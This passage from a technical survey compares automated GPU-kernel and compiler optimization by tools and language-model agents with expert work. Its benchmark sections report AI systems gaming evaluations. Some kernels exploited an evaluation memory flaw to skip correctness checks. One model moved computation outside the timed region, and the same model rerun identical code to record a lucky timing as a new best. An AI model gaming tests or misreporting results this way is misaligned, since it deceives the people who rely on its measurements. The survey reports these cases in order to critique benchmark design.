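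### What newer languages leave to the programmer

Several newer languages let programmers make some of the decisions that Triton makes for them. Others keep Triton's approach or automate more.

| Language | What the programmer controls | What remains automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Helion, from the PyTorch team | The calculation on each tile, usually without fixing the tile size | Generating Triton code and searching for tile sizes and other settings |
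| cuTile, from Nvidia | The calculation on each tile, much as in Triton | Dividing the work among threads and using matrix units and copy hardware |
| TileLang | Also which tiles go in shared memory or registers, and how many loading steps overlap | Most of the mapping to threads |
| Gluon, from Triton's developers | Also how threads share each tile, when copies start and finish, and which warps do which job | Lower-level translation, such as assigning registers |
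| CuTe DSL, from Nvidia | Nearly everything a CUDA programmer can control | Final translation to machine code |

Helion is therefore a higher-level language than Triton, and cuTile is at a similar level. TileLang, Gluon and CuTe DSL leave more decisions to the programmer than Triton does. Meta's TLX extensions, which the competing attention kernel uses, do the same within Triton by letting programmers assign work to warps and choose where the warps wait.

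CuTe DSL speeds up expert work but does not automate it. FlashAttention-4's developers wrote the kernel in this Python-based language, and could still insert individual GPU instructions when the language lacked something they needed. Compiling the forward pass took 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 for FlashAttention-3, which was written in C++. An expert can therefore try many more ideas in a day, but still has to come up with techniques such as the two alternating tiles.

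### How much of the gain is automatic

From the A100 to the B200, the best expert-written FlashAttention kernels became 7.0 times as fast, roughly matching the growth in the chips' peak rate. By the estimates above, attention in Triton became 3.4 to 5.0 times as fast, so automation achieved a good part of the speedup that the hardware allowed, but less than experts did. The comparison is rough because the two Triton kernels differ, and some of the gain credited to automation came from work that people at OpenAI and Nvidia did on the compiler.

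Triton's deficit also grew, from a factor of 1.3–1.5 for the forward pass on the A100 to 2.1–2.7 on the B200. If automated tools were gradually taking over the experts' work, one would expect the deficit to shrink.

Outside attention, torch.compile combines operations in many models that no expert would have time to optimize by hand. This reduces memory traffic, so it still helps on new chips even when the generated code does not use all their features. But a model whose operations are already combined does not get that speedup again when it moves to a new GPU.

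Experts' work also reaches people who never write kernels. FlashAttention-4's developers worked with Nvidia to add some of their techniques to cuDNN, and they report in their blog post, *FlashAttention-4*, that cuDNN's latest version performs similarly to their own kernel. A PyTorch user can get that speed by updating a library, and to the user the gain looks as automatic as one from a better compiler.

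Experts design the structure of these kernels and set the numerical parameters by measurement. They timed different tile sizes and amounts of overlap for FlashAttention-3, and different shares of exponentials calculated in software for FlashAttention-4. An autotuner can do this tuning, but people redesigned the structure for each chip, although systems such as *AVO* (2026) now have language models attempt that too.

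## What language models have gained on kernels

Language models write source code instead of choosing from a list of settings, so they can change a kernel's structure as well as its tile sizes. In tests from 2025, they roughly doubled the speed of ordinary PyTorch code. Their gains over the fastest attention kernels in 2026 were mostly below 10%.

### Writing, testing and timing in a loop

A model's first attempt at a kernel may not compile or may give wrong results, so most systems run the model in a loop:

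1. The model receives a working program, often a few lines of PyTorch, and writes a faster version in CUDA or Triton.
2. A script compiles the new version. If this fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.
3. The script runs both versions on the same inputs and checks that the outputs agree within a set tolerance.
4. If they agree, it times both. It may also run a profiler, which records where the time goes.
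5. The model reads the results and writes the next version.

The check in step 3 is essential because a language model can make any mistake a programmer can, whereas changing a Halide schedule can't change the output. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which 30–55% of the CUDA kernels that models wrote during evolutionary searches were incorrect.

Evolutionary search keeps many kernels at once, because a loop that improves only one can get stuck on a poor design. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which works this way. A person supplies a starting program, instructions and an evaluator that scores programs. AlphaEvolve picks programs from its database, has a model modify them, scores the results, and adds correct programs with high scores to the database. To preserve variety,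 it can keep several separate populations, or the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

In AlphaEvolve, fixed rules determine which programs the model sees and when to test them. Nvidia's *AVO* has an agent, a model that can use tools over many steps, make these decisions. The agent can read any earlier version, consult documentation, and run the compiler and profiler at any point.

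In reinforcement learning, the model writes many kernels, and training uses their scores to adjust its weights so that it becomes more likely to write fast and correct ones. Most of the computation happens before anyone uses the model on a new kernel, whereas an evolutionary search has to run its trials every time. Oliaro and colleagues say that models trained with reinforcement learning and run in a fixed loop are competitive on single operations but fail on networks that require merging several operations. TTT-Discover combines both methods by updating the model's weights during the search.

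### Against ordinary PyTorch

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave models 250 pieces of PyTorch code to speed up. *STARK* (2025) describes the three levels of difficulty: single operations such as a matrix multiplication, short sequences of operations that a kernel can merge, and complete neural networks.

KernelBench scores models by fast_p, the percentage of their kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline. If a model writes ten kernels and six are correct, with speedups of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.3, its fast₁ score is 30% and its fast₂ score is 10%. The best models in early 2025 matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of cases, though they did better when they could see the results of running and profiling their code.

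These scores were low partly because little money was spent on each task. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) repeated the experiment with a more elaborate loop. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, removed 45 flawed tasks and added 14 based on newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. Its agent ran eight attempts in parallel on an H100 and started each new attempt from an earlier one, chosen by speed. Most models got 300 attempts per task, at a cost of up to $35, compared with about $1 in the original tests.

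METR took the best kernel from any model for each task in the original results and found an average speedup of 1.05×. With METR's agent, the same three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) reached 1.81×. A newer and cheaper model, o3-mini, reached 1.81× by itself, and the best kernels from all the models together averaged 2.01×. Most of the improvement therefore came from more attempts and a better agent loop, not from better models.

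METR estimated that optimizing a program with o3-mini pays for itself once the program has run for 27 hours on an H100. At the average speedup, this saves about 12 hours of GPU time. A human specialist may charge thousands of dollars for one kernel, so cheap automatic tuning could help small projects that would never hire a specialist.

The speedups are still modest compared with those of the earlier systems, because the baseline was ordinary PyTorch. As the previous section described, torch.compile made a different set of models 2.27 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch on an A100, without a language model. The two figures are not directly comparable, but they show how much of the available speedup a compiler can already achieve. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) similarly found that language models rarely beat automatic compilation on compute-bound operations, but can beat ordinary PyTorch on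 memory-bound ones by merging steps.

### How early claims came out too high

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that combined a language model with evolutionary search. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over common PyTorch operations. Within days, people who tested the published kernels found that at least one ran slower than the code it was supposed to replace. Sakana acknowledged that some kernels had exploited a memory flaw in its evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. The company apologized and began revising its paper and results.

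METR found a likely case of such a flaw. PyTorch's torch.empty function reserves memory without clearing it. If the test runs the reference program first and then releases its output, the new kernel may receive the same memory with the right answer still in it. A kernel that computes nothing would then pass the test in almost no time. METR removed one result that was far too fast after inspecting the code and concluding that this was the likely cause.

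Evolutionary search makes these flaws more damaging. A kernel that omits required computation scores very well, so the system keeps it and builds later versions on it.

A kernel could also pass some KernelBench tasks without doing the intended computation. The benchmark accepts any output within 0.01 of the correct value, so if all the correct values lie between −0.01 and 0.01, a kernel that writes only zeros passes. Other tasks take the average of a softmax, a function whose outputs always add up to 1. For a list of n numbers, that average is always 1/n, so a kernel can ignore its input. METR removed both kinds of task. It also removed tasks whose outputs varied too little between tests, because a kernel could store the answer and return it again.

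Timing can also fail when a GPU program puts work in a separate queue and returns before the work has finished, which stops the timer early. METR removed 17 solutions that used such queues because it could not time them reliably.

Very short tasks caused a different problem, since the fixed time needed to start a kernel can hide how good the kernel is. *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision by the benchmark's developers at the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, enlarged many of the inputs, so that one simple operation took 6.97 milliseconds instead of 0.013. *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened the tests by lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 and increasing the number of timed runs from 10 to 128.

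A weak baseline inflates speedups even when the test is perfect. SOL-ExecBench, by Lin and colleagues, instead scores kernels against the hardware's performance limit. Its software, SOLAR, uses a refined form of the roofline rule to calculate a minimum running time for each task. The tests run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that makes the scoring harder to manipulate.

*SOLAR* (2026) applies the method to both benchmarks. The table gives the geometric mean speedup that would bring the existing code to the ceiling.

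| Benchmark | Tasks | Possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, level 1 | Single operations | 4.3× |
| KernelBench, level 2 | Short sequences | 21.6× |
| KernelBench, level 3 | Whole networks | 54.6× |
| SOL-ExecBench | 1,480 single operations | 11.0× |
| SOL-ExecBench | 1,299 sequences | 10.2× |
| SOL-ExecBench | 518 kernels for low-precision numbers | 35.8× |
| SOL-ExecBench | 660 attention kernels | 18.8× |

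KernelBench has 100 tasks at each of the first two levels and 50 at the third, so the average ceiling across all tasks is a speedup of about 13.6×. If that also held for METR's tasks and its H100, an average speedup of 2.01× would leave the kernels almost seven times slower than the ceiling. The true gap is large but probably smaller than this, because the KernelBench figures assume that a kernel can merge steps and keep all intermediate results on the chip, which is rarely possible for a whole network.

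### Against code already in production

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced kernel results for AlphaEvolve that used a stronger baseline. One kernel multiplies matrices during training of Google's Gemini models. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that chooses its tile sizes, and Google reported that the kernel became 23% faster on average than it was with the engineers' rule. A language model wrote the new rule, whereas Yotov and colleagues had devised a formula of this kind for ATLAS by hand.

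The faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. A 23% speedup removes about 19% of a kernel's running time, so by Amdahl's law the kernel must have taken about 5% of the total, since 19% of 5% is roughly 1%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than about 5%. A 1% saving is still worthwhile on a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel 32% faster. This gain is larger than the 23%, but it applied to one configuration of one model, so it is weak evidence about attention kernels in general.

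Meta's recommendation systems have to run on chips from several vendors and on Meta's own accelerators. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that writes kernels for all of them. Its kernels passed the correctness tests in all 480 combinations of operation and chip that Meta tried, and they made production workloads 1.25 to 17 times as fast. Development time fell from weeks to hours. The models' training data did not cover Meta's own chips, so the system supplied the hardware information from a knowledge base.

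The upper end of that range can't come from a well-tuned baseline, because code can become 17 times as fast only if it previously ran at less than 6% of its maximum speed, unless the new version raises that maximum by merging steps. The range probably includes both operations that specialists had already tuned and operations that nobody had worked on. For Meta, covering 480 combinations may matter more than the speedup on any one of them, because Meta could never assign an expert to each.

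### Against the best attention kernels

In early 2025, METR's agents could not adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints. METR doubted that a similar agent could ever write such sophisticated kernels, partly because the models could produce only a limited amount of text at a time. A year later, agents were writing attention kernels competitive with the best ones on Nvidia's newest chips.

Nvidia ran AVO for seven days on B200 GPUs with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent tried more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions. From the start, it could read the expert-written source code of FlashAttention-4. Its best kernel reached 1,668 trillion operations per second, about 74% of the chip's peak.

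For masked attention, this kernel was 5.0–10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4–3.5% faster than cuDNN 9.19. Without masking, it was 1.8–2.4% faster than cuDNN on longer texts, but the difference on shorter texts was too small to measure. By Proebsting's estimate, compiler improvements take just under a year to speed up code by 3.5%.

Because the agent had tuned the kernel on the same eight configurations used for these comparisons, Nvidia also tested it on 80 configurations. The average gain was 3.0% over FlashAttention-4 and rose to 10.0% over cuDNN, mainly because cuDNN was slower on long texts in large batches. The kernel beat FlashAttention-4 in 74 of the 80 cases and cuDNN in 68. These results suggest that the improvement is real, but they also show that the size of a small gain depends heavily on the choice of tests.

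One of the agent's structural changes removed a check that made threads wait for one another. On every pass, the kernel had checked whether any thread needed to rescale its results for a new running maximum. It now always calculates a scaling factor and uses 1 if nothing has changed. This adds a little arithmetic but avoids the waiting, and it made unmasked attention 8.1% faster than in the previous version.

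Another change was closer to an autotuner's work. In the units that AVO uses, each processor on the chip has 2,048 registers to divide among 16 warps. Like FlashAttention-4, the agent's kernel gave 192 to each of eight warps, 80 to each of four and 48 to each of the other four. Profiling showed that the warps with 80 were running out of registers and had to keep values in slower memory. The agent changed the division to 184, 88 and 56 and gained 2.1%.

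AVO's gains on other kernels were larger where the baseline had been optimized less. On triangle attention, an operation in models of protein structure, the agent's kernels took about 5% less time than Nvidia's library. On GatedDeltaNet, a newer alternative to attention, its kernel was up to 4.1 times as fast as an open-source library written in Triton.

AVO did less well with a smaller budget. In a test of three attention tasks on an H100, with about 11 hours for each, its kernels were 31% faster on average than those of the best competing evolutionary system. But they were faster than expert-written reference kernels on only 60% of the workloads for one task and 10.5% for another.

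Oliaro and colleagues tried a different method with their agent, KernelSeek. A person watched the agent's work and asked short questions, for instance whether a limit the agent had reported came from the hardware or from its own design. The agent wrote all the code. It started from slow kernels and produced one for the H200, a later version of the H100, and another for the B200. Its developers tested them on a much wider range of cases than AVO's, including short texts and unusual forms of masking. The speedups shrink as the baseline gets stronger:

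| Chip | Over FlashAttention | Over the fastest open-source kernel | Over the fastest kernel, including cuDNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.16× (FlashAttention-3) | 1.16× | 1.10× |
| B200 | 1.46× (FlashAttention-4) | 1.39× | 1.07× |

The last column compares KernelSeek with the fastest competitor in each case. On the B200, KernelSeek matched or beat that competitor in only 63 of 124 cases. Much of the average gain came from very short tasks, where FlashAttention-4 loses time before the kernel starts. KernelSeek was 8% slower than the fastest alternative on the standard tests that developers of attention kernels use in their own papers, and 2% faster on cases from SOL-ExecBench, which resemble real use.

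This work also needed more human help than AVO's. Across 16 sessions, people sent 162 messages while the agent made about 11,500 calls to compilers, profilers and other tools. The people used their knowledge of computer systems to decide which questions to ask, but they wrote no kernel code.

### Anthropic's training-code task

Some much larger speedups come from AI companies' tests of their own models. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the speedup rose from about 3× to about 52× in less than a year. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes Anthropic's tests of that model, gives the results for the releases in between.

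| Model | Date | Speedup over starting code | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | about 3× | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× | about 5.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34× | 2.1× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 51.9× | 1.5× |

From the first row to the last, the result doubled about every 2.7 months. This rate measures how quickly the models improved at one task, not how quickly programs in use got faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a speedup of real training.

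Since the final program is 52 times as fast as the starting code, the starting code ran at less than 2% of the achievable speed, at least for the computation as the new version performs it. Chen's hand-tuned matrix multiplication was about 140 times as fast as compiled C, yet barely faster than Intel's library. Similarly, the final program here may only match what good engineers already use. Anthropic has not compared it with production training code.

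hugobowne's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card, gives a speedup of 399× on a kernel task in the same set of tests. The starting code must therefore have run at about 0.25% of its maximum possible speed or less.

Comparing the model with people is more useful because they start from the same code. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4× speedup, so Mythos Preview's program was about 13 times as fast as that researcher's would be. But this doesn't show how much a specialist could speed up the code in several weeks, the kind of effort behind the best attention kernels.

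Exploits also occurred in this task. In at least one trial, Mythos Preview moved the main computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured little more than a lookup. Anthropic excluded the trials that failed its validation, and people reviewed all the highest-scoring trials.

In a separate optimization job, the same model ran about 160 further experiments, most of them on identical code, to try for a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best even though it had noted a typical time of 7.58. That apparent 1.4% gain is larger than some of AVO's gains over cuDNN. Nvidia guarded against lucky measurements by averaging ten runs of every comparison.

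### Where the curves flatten

Several of these projects also recorded how speed changed as the search went on:

| Search | Point in the search | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| METR's agent with 300 attempts per task, H100 | Attempts 200–300 | Still rising |
| Oliaro and colleagues' unaided agent, H200 | Step 35 | 0.48× FlashAttention-3 |
| The same | Step 133 | At most 0.50× |
| KernelSeek with evolutionary search, B200 | Start | 0.29× FlashAttention-4 |
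| The same | Generation 1 | 0.68× |
| The same | Generation 4 | 0.78× |
| AVO, unmasked attention, B200 | Version 20 | 8.1% over previous version |
| The same | Version 30 | 1.1% over previous version |
| The same | Version 33 | 2.1% over previous version |

The unaided agent is a clear case of search saturation. Oliaro and colleagues built it before KernelSeek and gave it profiling results, documentation and a memory for storing lessons, but no human guidance. It made all its progress in the first 35 steps, which took about 45 hours. The next 98 steps produced no improvement beyond measurement noise. The whole run cost $660. FlashAttention-3 ran twice as fast on the same chip, so the hardware limit can't explain the stall.

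The agent stopped making progress partly because of its own notes. It recorded that one configuration had reached a limit set by the number of registers, although FlashAttention-3 did not hit that limit. In later sessions, the agent read this conclusion without the reasoning behind it and did not question it. The system was supposed to try new designs when progress stopped, but 36 of its 37 restarts began from the same earlier version.

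KernelSeek reached 1.13× FlashAttention-3 on the same 26 test configurations, with 40 messages from a person. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each agent ran only once and KernelSeek had spent the previous two days on a similar kernel. But the prompts that helped it progress were often simple. At one point the agent treated its current result as the limit, until a question led it to profile the program around the kernel. The profile showed that every call spent a few microseconds filling memory unnecessarily, and removing this step raised the average from 1.02× to 1.13×.

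The same thing happened in the evolutionary search on the B200. It stalled at 0.78× the speed of FlashAttention-4, although by then its kernel needed fewer clock cycles. The remaining gap came from copying data outside the kernel, which the search had never covered. Fixing this brought the program level with FlashAttention-4.

Instead of these questions, AVO uses an automatic supervisor that reviews the run and suggests new directions when progress stops. In a 24-hour test on one attention task, the kernel took 18.4 microseconds with the supervisor and 34.6 without it. Removing the documentation and example kernels raised the time only to 18.8. Sharing kernels between eight parallel runs cut kernel times by 4–13% compared with the best of eight separate runs. So at least some of the flattening came from how the agents searched, and better methods could postpone it.

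Attention kernels are closer to the hardware's limit than most kernels. AVO's kernel reached 74% of the B200's peak, so it could become at most 1.35 times as fast. The competing kernel described in the previous section reached 79%, so 74% was not the practical limit, but no later version can match the 2.1× gain of FlashAttention-3 on the H100. In Anthropic's task, the gain from each new model has shrunk from 5.5× to 1.5×. This might be an early sign of a ceiling, or it could reflect the shorter time between releases. There is no way to tell without an estimate of the fastest possible program.

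There is still little evidence on generational saturation. KernelSeek's average gain over the fastest available kernels was 10% on the H200 and 7% on the newer B200, but the two sets of tests differ, and the agent had to write a separate and much longer kernel for the B200. In about 30 minutes and without human guidance, AVO adapted its attention kernel to a common variant in which groups of attention heads share some of their data. The adapted kernel's gains were up to 7.0% over cuDNN and 9.3% over FlashAttention-4. But this was a new workload on the same chip, which is an easier step than moving to a chip with different instructions.

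## Whether language models differ in kind from earlier optimizers

ATLAS, Halide and TVM could find only the code that their search spaces contained, and people had to widen those spaces when new chips brought new instructions. Those who think language models escape this limit argue that models can edit any code, apply knowledge from other tasks and chips, improve with each generation, and change the algorithm itself. If all four claims are true, an optimizer could adapt itself to new hardware and keep finding improvements where earlier systems stopped.

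### Rewriting a compiler's rules

Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Magellan* that a model does better when it can write a whole rule as ordinary code than when it can only combine inputs that people chose. Their system, also called Magellan, uses AlphaEvolve to rewrite LLVM's decision rules, such as the one that determines when to inline a function. A language model writes the rule in C++ and can leave its numerical constants for an autotuner to set. Magellan then compiles a large program with the new rule, measures the program's size or speed, and uses the result to guide the next version.

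One experiment, which aimed to make programs smaller, is an almost direct test of the claim about editing any code. In the restricted version, the model could use only 38 facts about each function call, which engineers had earlier selected for a neural network. In the free version, it could look up any information LLVM has about the program. The restricted search improved quickly, then levelled off with programs 4.27% smaller than those LLVM's own rule produces. The free search started from a worse position but reached 5.23% after the same day and a half. The larger search space therefore delayed the point at which the search stopped improving.

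That freedom also wasted many trials. When the model wrote complete rules, including the constants, over 65% were invalid. When an autotuner chose the constants, the share dropped to 13%, and the search passed 5% in about five hours. The model still designed the rules, but the autotuner was much like ATLAS's search.

MLGO, Google's earlier system, already used a neural network for this decision, so it is a better baseline than LLVM's own rule. Across more than ten programs, Magellan's rule reduced size by 8.79% on average and the two-year-old network by 8.52%, so the programs compiled with Magellan's rule were only about 0.3% smaller. Magellan's practical advantage is that its rule is 143 lines of readable C++, which people can maintain like any other part of the compiler.

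Speed was harder to improve. The test program was clang, built with profile-guided and link-time optimization. Starting from a rule that never inlines anything, Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck at 2.4% slower than LLVM's rule. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, from the same start, did not beat LLVM's rule in about a week. It beat LLVM's rule, by 0.61%, only when it started from the older model's best rule.

The plateau therefore came from search saturation, and a better model with a better starting point got past it. But a 0.61% speedup equals about two months of progress at Proebsting's rate, or four months to a year at the slower rates found in most compiler tests. The speedup was also measured on clang, the program on which Magellan scored its candidates. For register allocation, Magellan's best rule gave every value the same priority and came within 0.15% of the performance of LLVM's elaborate rule. Some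 compiler decisions may leave little room for further speedup, whether a person or a model writes the rule.

Like MLGO's neural networks, Magellan's rules can't make a program incorrect, because LLVM lets them choose only among legal changes. A model that rewrites a whole kernel has more freedom but doesn't have this guarantee.

### Chips with little public code

*CANNBot-CAKE* (2026) attributes models' success at writing kernels for Nvidia's GPUs to the large amount of public code for these chips, which lets a model adapt patterns it has effectively seen before. Huawei's Ascend chips, a type of neural processing unit (NPU), are a useful test because little code for them is public. Each operation on them also needs two programs, one that divides up the data and one that schedules the computation on the chip. *AscendCraft* (2026) adds that strict rules on memory alignment and synchronizing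 the chip's units leave less room for error.

As of mid-2025, most models tested on *NPUEval* (2025), a benchmark for AMD's NPUs, could easily write code that handles one number at a time but struggled to use the vector instructions well. Code that doesn't use them well can pass a correctness test and still run far below the chip's peak performance.

Developers have since tried to supply the missing knowledge. CANNBot-CAKE, for example, chooses among four ways to generate a kernel, based on the operation's structure and the scores of previous attempts. AscendCraft has the model write in a specialized language and translates the result into Ascend code. KernelEvolve relies on a knowledge base for Meta's own chips. AVO, by contrast, did almost as well on an Nvidia GPU without documentation and example kernels as with them, presumably because its model had learned most of what it needed during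 training.

What a language model learned in training is least useful when a new kind of chip has just come out, which is when the performance gap is likely to be largest. Documentation can partly replace that knowledge, and writing it is usually less work than extending a code generator. For the Pentium 4, ATLAS needed experts who could write kernels with the new vector instructions, whereas a model can at least attempt such a kernel after reading the manual.

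Earlier optimizers also carried some knowledge between tasks. AutoTVM's cost model could reuse what it learned from other operations, but Halide's cost model was much less useful on a different kind of processor. Language models can transfer a far wider range of knowledge, including techniques that people have described only in words.

### A C compiler written by agents

An experiment at Anthropic gives some support to the claim that the optimizer improves with each generation. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes giving successive Claude models the same job of writing an optimizing C compiler from scratch. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce one that worked. Opus 4.5's compiler passed large test suites but could not build any real large project. In early 2026, 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux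 kernel for three types of processor. This took two weeks and cost just under $20,000.

Earlier optimizers improved only when developers worked on them. Rerunning ATLAS's search a year later didn't make it better, and Halide's improved schedulers of 2016 and 2019 each took a research project. General progress in AI improves an optimizer that uses a language model, even if nobody works on compilers.

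The compiler was much less impressive at producing fast code. Although Carlini had assigned one agent to this goal, he reports that the compiler's output was less efficient than GCC's with all optimizations off. The blog post *CCC vs GCC* (2026) and Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* provide independent timings. The table shows how long programs built with Claude's compiler ran, as a multiple of their running time when built with GCC.

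| Program | Compared with GCC -O0 | Compared with GCC -O2 |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite, 42 database operations | 737× | 1,242× |
| SQLite without the slowest operation | about 10× | about 20× |
| Small test with 32 variables | 4.2× | 41.6× |
| Turing machine simulator | about 0.9× | 2.76× |

(The second row is an estimate from rounded totals.)

The figure of 737 is misleading as a measure of code quality, because a single query took 98% of the time. That query took 0.047 seconds with GCC and more than two hours with Claude's compiler. The blog post attributes this to inefficient use of registers, repeated over about a billion steps. But if each step takes four times as long, so does the whole query, however many steps there are. GCC's version also can't have run a billion steps in 0.047 seconds, since that would be 21 billion a second. The two builds probably did different amounts of work, perhaps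 because Claude's compiler introduced an error that made SQLite search its data in a slower way but still return the right answer.

On the other tests, the code ranged from slightly faster than GCC's unoptimized output to about ten times slower. The main weakness was register allocation. Claude's compiler kept copying values between memory locations through one register instead of keeping the most frequently used values in registers. *lccc*, a modified version of the compiler, adds a standard register allocator and several other well-known optimizations. According to its developer's figures, most of the small test programs then took 1.3 to 1.8 times as long to run as with GCC -O2. Much of the original gap seems to have come from the lack of techniques that textbooks already cover.

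Claude's compiler also produced the same file at -O0 and -O2, because it runs its 15 optimization passes at every level. Proebsting's method would therefore measure no gain from those passes, another sign of how much the method depends on what a compiler does at -O0.

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, examined the source code of the Claude C Compiler and wrote, "I see nothing novel in this implementation" (Lattner 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). He found a design much like LLVM's, and several choices that seemed designed to pass the tests instead of handling C programs in general. He concluded that models are very good at assembling known techniques when success is easy to measure, but that progress in compilers has come from new ideas, for which no test exists yet.

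Carlini's method supports the point about tests. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in the Linux kernel, he had GCC compile most of the files and Claude's compiler the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled. This works only if a correct compiler already exists. Carlini also says the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6, since new features and fixes often broke something else.

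Lattner's criticism matters less for speed than for originality. A user whose program runs twice as fast doesn't care whether the technique is new, and old techniques can recover most of the speed that compilers miss in matrix multiplication. The experiment is also weak evidence about how well models optimize, because speed was only one of its goals and the timings date from February 2026. It does show that models learned to write a working compiler well before they learned to produce fast code, which is a different skill.

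### The case for continuity

Lattner regards AI coding as another step in automation, and much of the evidence on kernels fits that view. The best attention kernels already run close to the hardware's limit, so language models, like any other optimizer, have little room to improve them.

Many of the reported gains also resemble ATLAS's. AlphaEvolve sped up a Gemini kernel with a better rule for choosing tile sizes, and Magellan uses a conventional autotuner to set its constants. But models also make structural changes. AVO removed waiting between threads, which an autotuner could have done only if someone had listed it as an option.

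Language models do differ from earlier optimizers in correctness, but the difference counts against them, because their kernels are only as trustworthy as the tests they pass. Better tests reduce this problem. Limiting the model to safe choices, as Magellan does, also reduces it, but gives up part of the freedom that was supposed to set models apart.

Amdahl's law also limits how much a model can speed up the development of its successor. Suppose that kernels the model can still improve take up half of training time, and that training takes up half of the time needed to develop the next model. If the kernels become 20% faster, training takes about 8% less time and the whole development about 4% less. The measured gain from AlphaEvolve was smaller than in this hypothetical case, as its faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

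Those who think language models differ in kind from earlier optimizers can reply that the models also help with other parts of AI development, such as designing experiments and writing ordinary code. That may be true, but then the optimizer improves mainly because companies train better models, rather than because kernels get faster. Most of that progress would occur even if nobody used the models to write kernels.

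### When the algorithm can change

A better algorithm might need fewer operations, so it could speed up a program even when the hardware ceiling stops a chip from performing more operations per second. Compilers almost never replace one algorithm with another, whereas a language model can turn a bubble sort into a mergesort on request. Models have also found some new algorithms. Chen, Novikov and colleagues credit AlphaEvolve with algorithmic improvements in several fields, and its predecessor FunSearch with better solutions to problems such as bin packing (fitting objects into as few containers as possible). If this ability is what matters, the history of algorithms may be a better guide than the history of compilers.

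*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, by Sherry and Thompson (2021), is the broadest survey. They used 57 textbooks to identify 113 algorithm families, each a set of algorithms that solve the same problem exactly. They counted an algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with problem size than that of earlier algorithms in the family. The median family improved by 6% a year for problems with a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion.

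Problem size matters so much because an algorithm with a better growth rate has a larger advantage on larger inputs. Replacing bubble sort with mergesort reduces the comparisons by a factor of about 50 for a thousand items and 25,000 for a million. Spread over 50 years, those gains would be 8% and 22% a year, although each arrives in one step.

Solvers, which are general programs for hard mathematical problems, have also improved quickly. Linear programming finds the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of linear constraints, such as how much to ship from each warehouse. Mixed-integer programming also requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran the best old and new solvers on the same computer. The new ones were about 9 times as fast at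 linear programming and about 50 times as fast at mixed-integer programming. Hardware became about 20 times faster over the same period.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports an even higher rate. On 1,892 mixed-integer problems, commercial solvers doubled their speed every 13 months for 21 years, with the hardware held fixed. The table converts these and other results to doubling times. The three rows for CPLEX, a commercial solver, come from earlier studies that Koch and colleagues summarize.

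| What improved | Period | Gain | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most compilers, on existing C and C++ programs | 2002–2025 | 0.6–1.8% a year | 40–110 |
| Median algorithm family, thousand items | From first algorithm | 6% a year | 12 |
| The same, million items | From first algorithm | 15% a year | 5.0 |
| The same, billion items | From first algorithm | 28% a year | 2.8 |
| Linear programming, best solvers | 2001–2020 | 9× | 6.0 |
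| Mixed-integer programming, best solvers | 2001–2020 | 50× | 3.4 |
| CPLEX, mixed-integer | 1991–2007 | 68× | 2.6 |
| CPLEX, mixed-integer | 1997–2002 | 12× | 1.4 |
| CPLEX, mixed-integer | 2002–2012 | 4.7× | 4.5 |
| Commercial solvers, mixed-integer | 21 years | 2× every 13 months | 1.1 |

Nearly all of these rates are far above those of compilers. Koch and colleagues also ran a small test that bears on Proebsting's law. The part of CPLEX that handles network flows seems to have stayed essentially the same between versions 7 and 12. It ran at the same speed in both versions on the same machine, and Koch and colleagues judged the compiler's overall effect to be small.

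The figures for mixed-integer programming differ widely. A doubling every 13 months for 21 years would be a speedup of nearly 700,000×, compared with 50× in the study of 2001 to 2020. The periods, the problems and the treatment of problems that a solver could not finish all differ. An average speedup can include only problems that the old solver finished, unless one assigns a time to its failures. In one standard collection, new solvers can finish 149 problems within 24 hours that none of the old solvers could, so the 50× leaves out some of the largest gains. The 50× also includes some gain from parallel hardware, because Koch and colleagues let the new solvers use up to eight threads while most of the old ones used one.

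### Jumps and backlogs

The progress behind these averages was uneven. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), one new version of a commercial solver brought an almost tenfold speedup. Its developers had added cutting planes, extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. A chart of the solvers' progress labels this jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog", because much of the theory had existed for years before anyone made it work in a commercial product.

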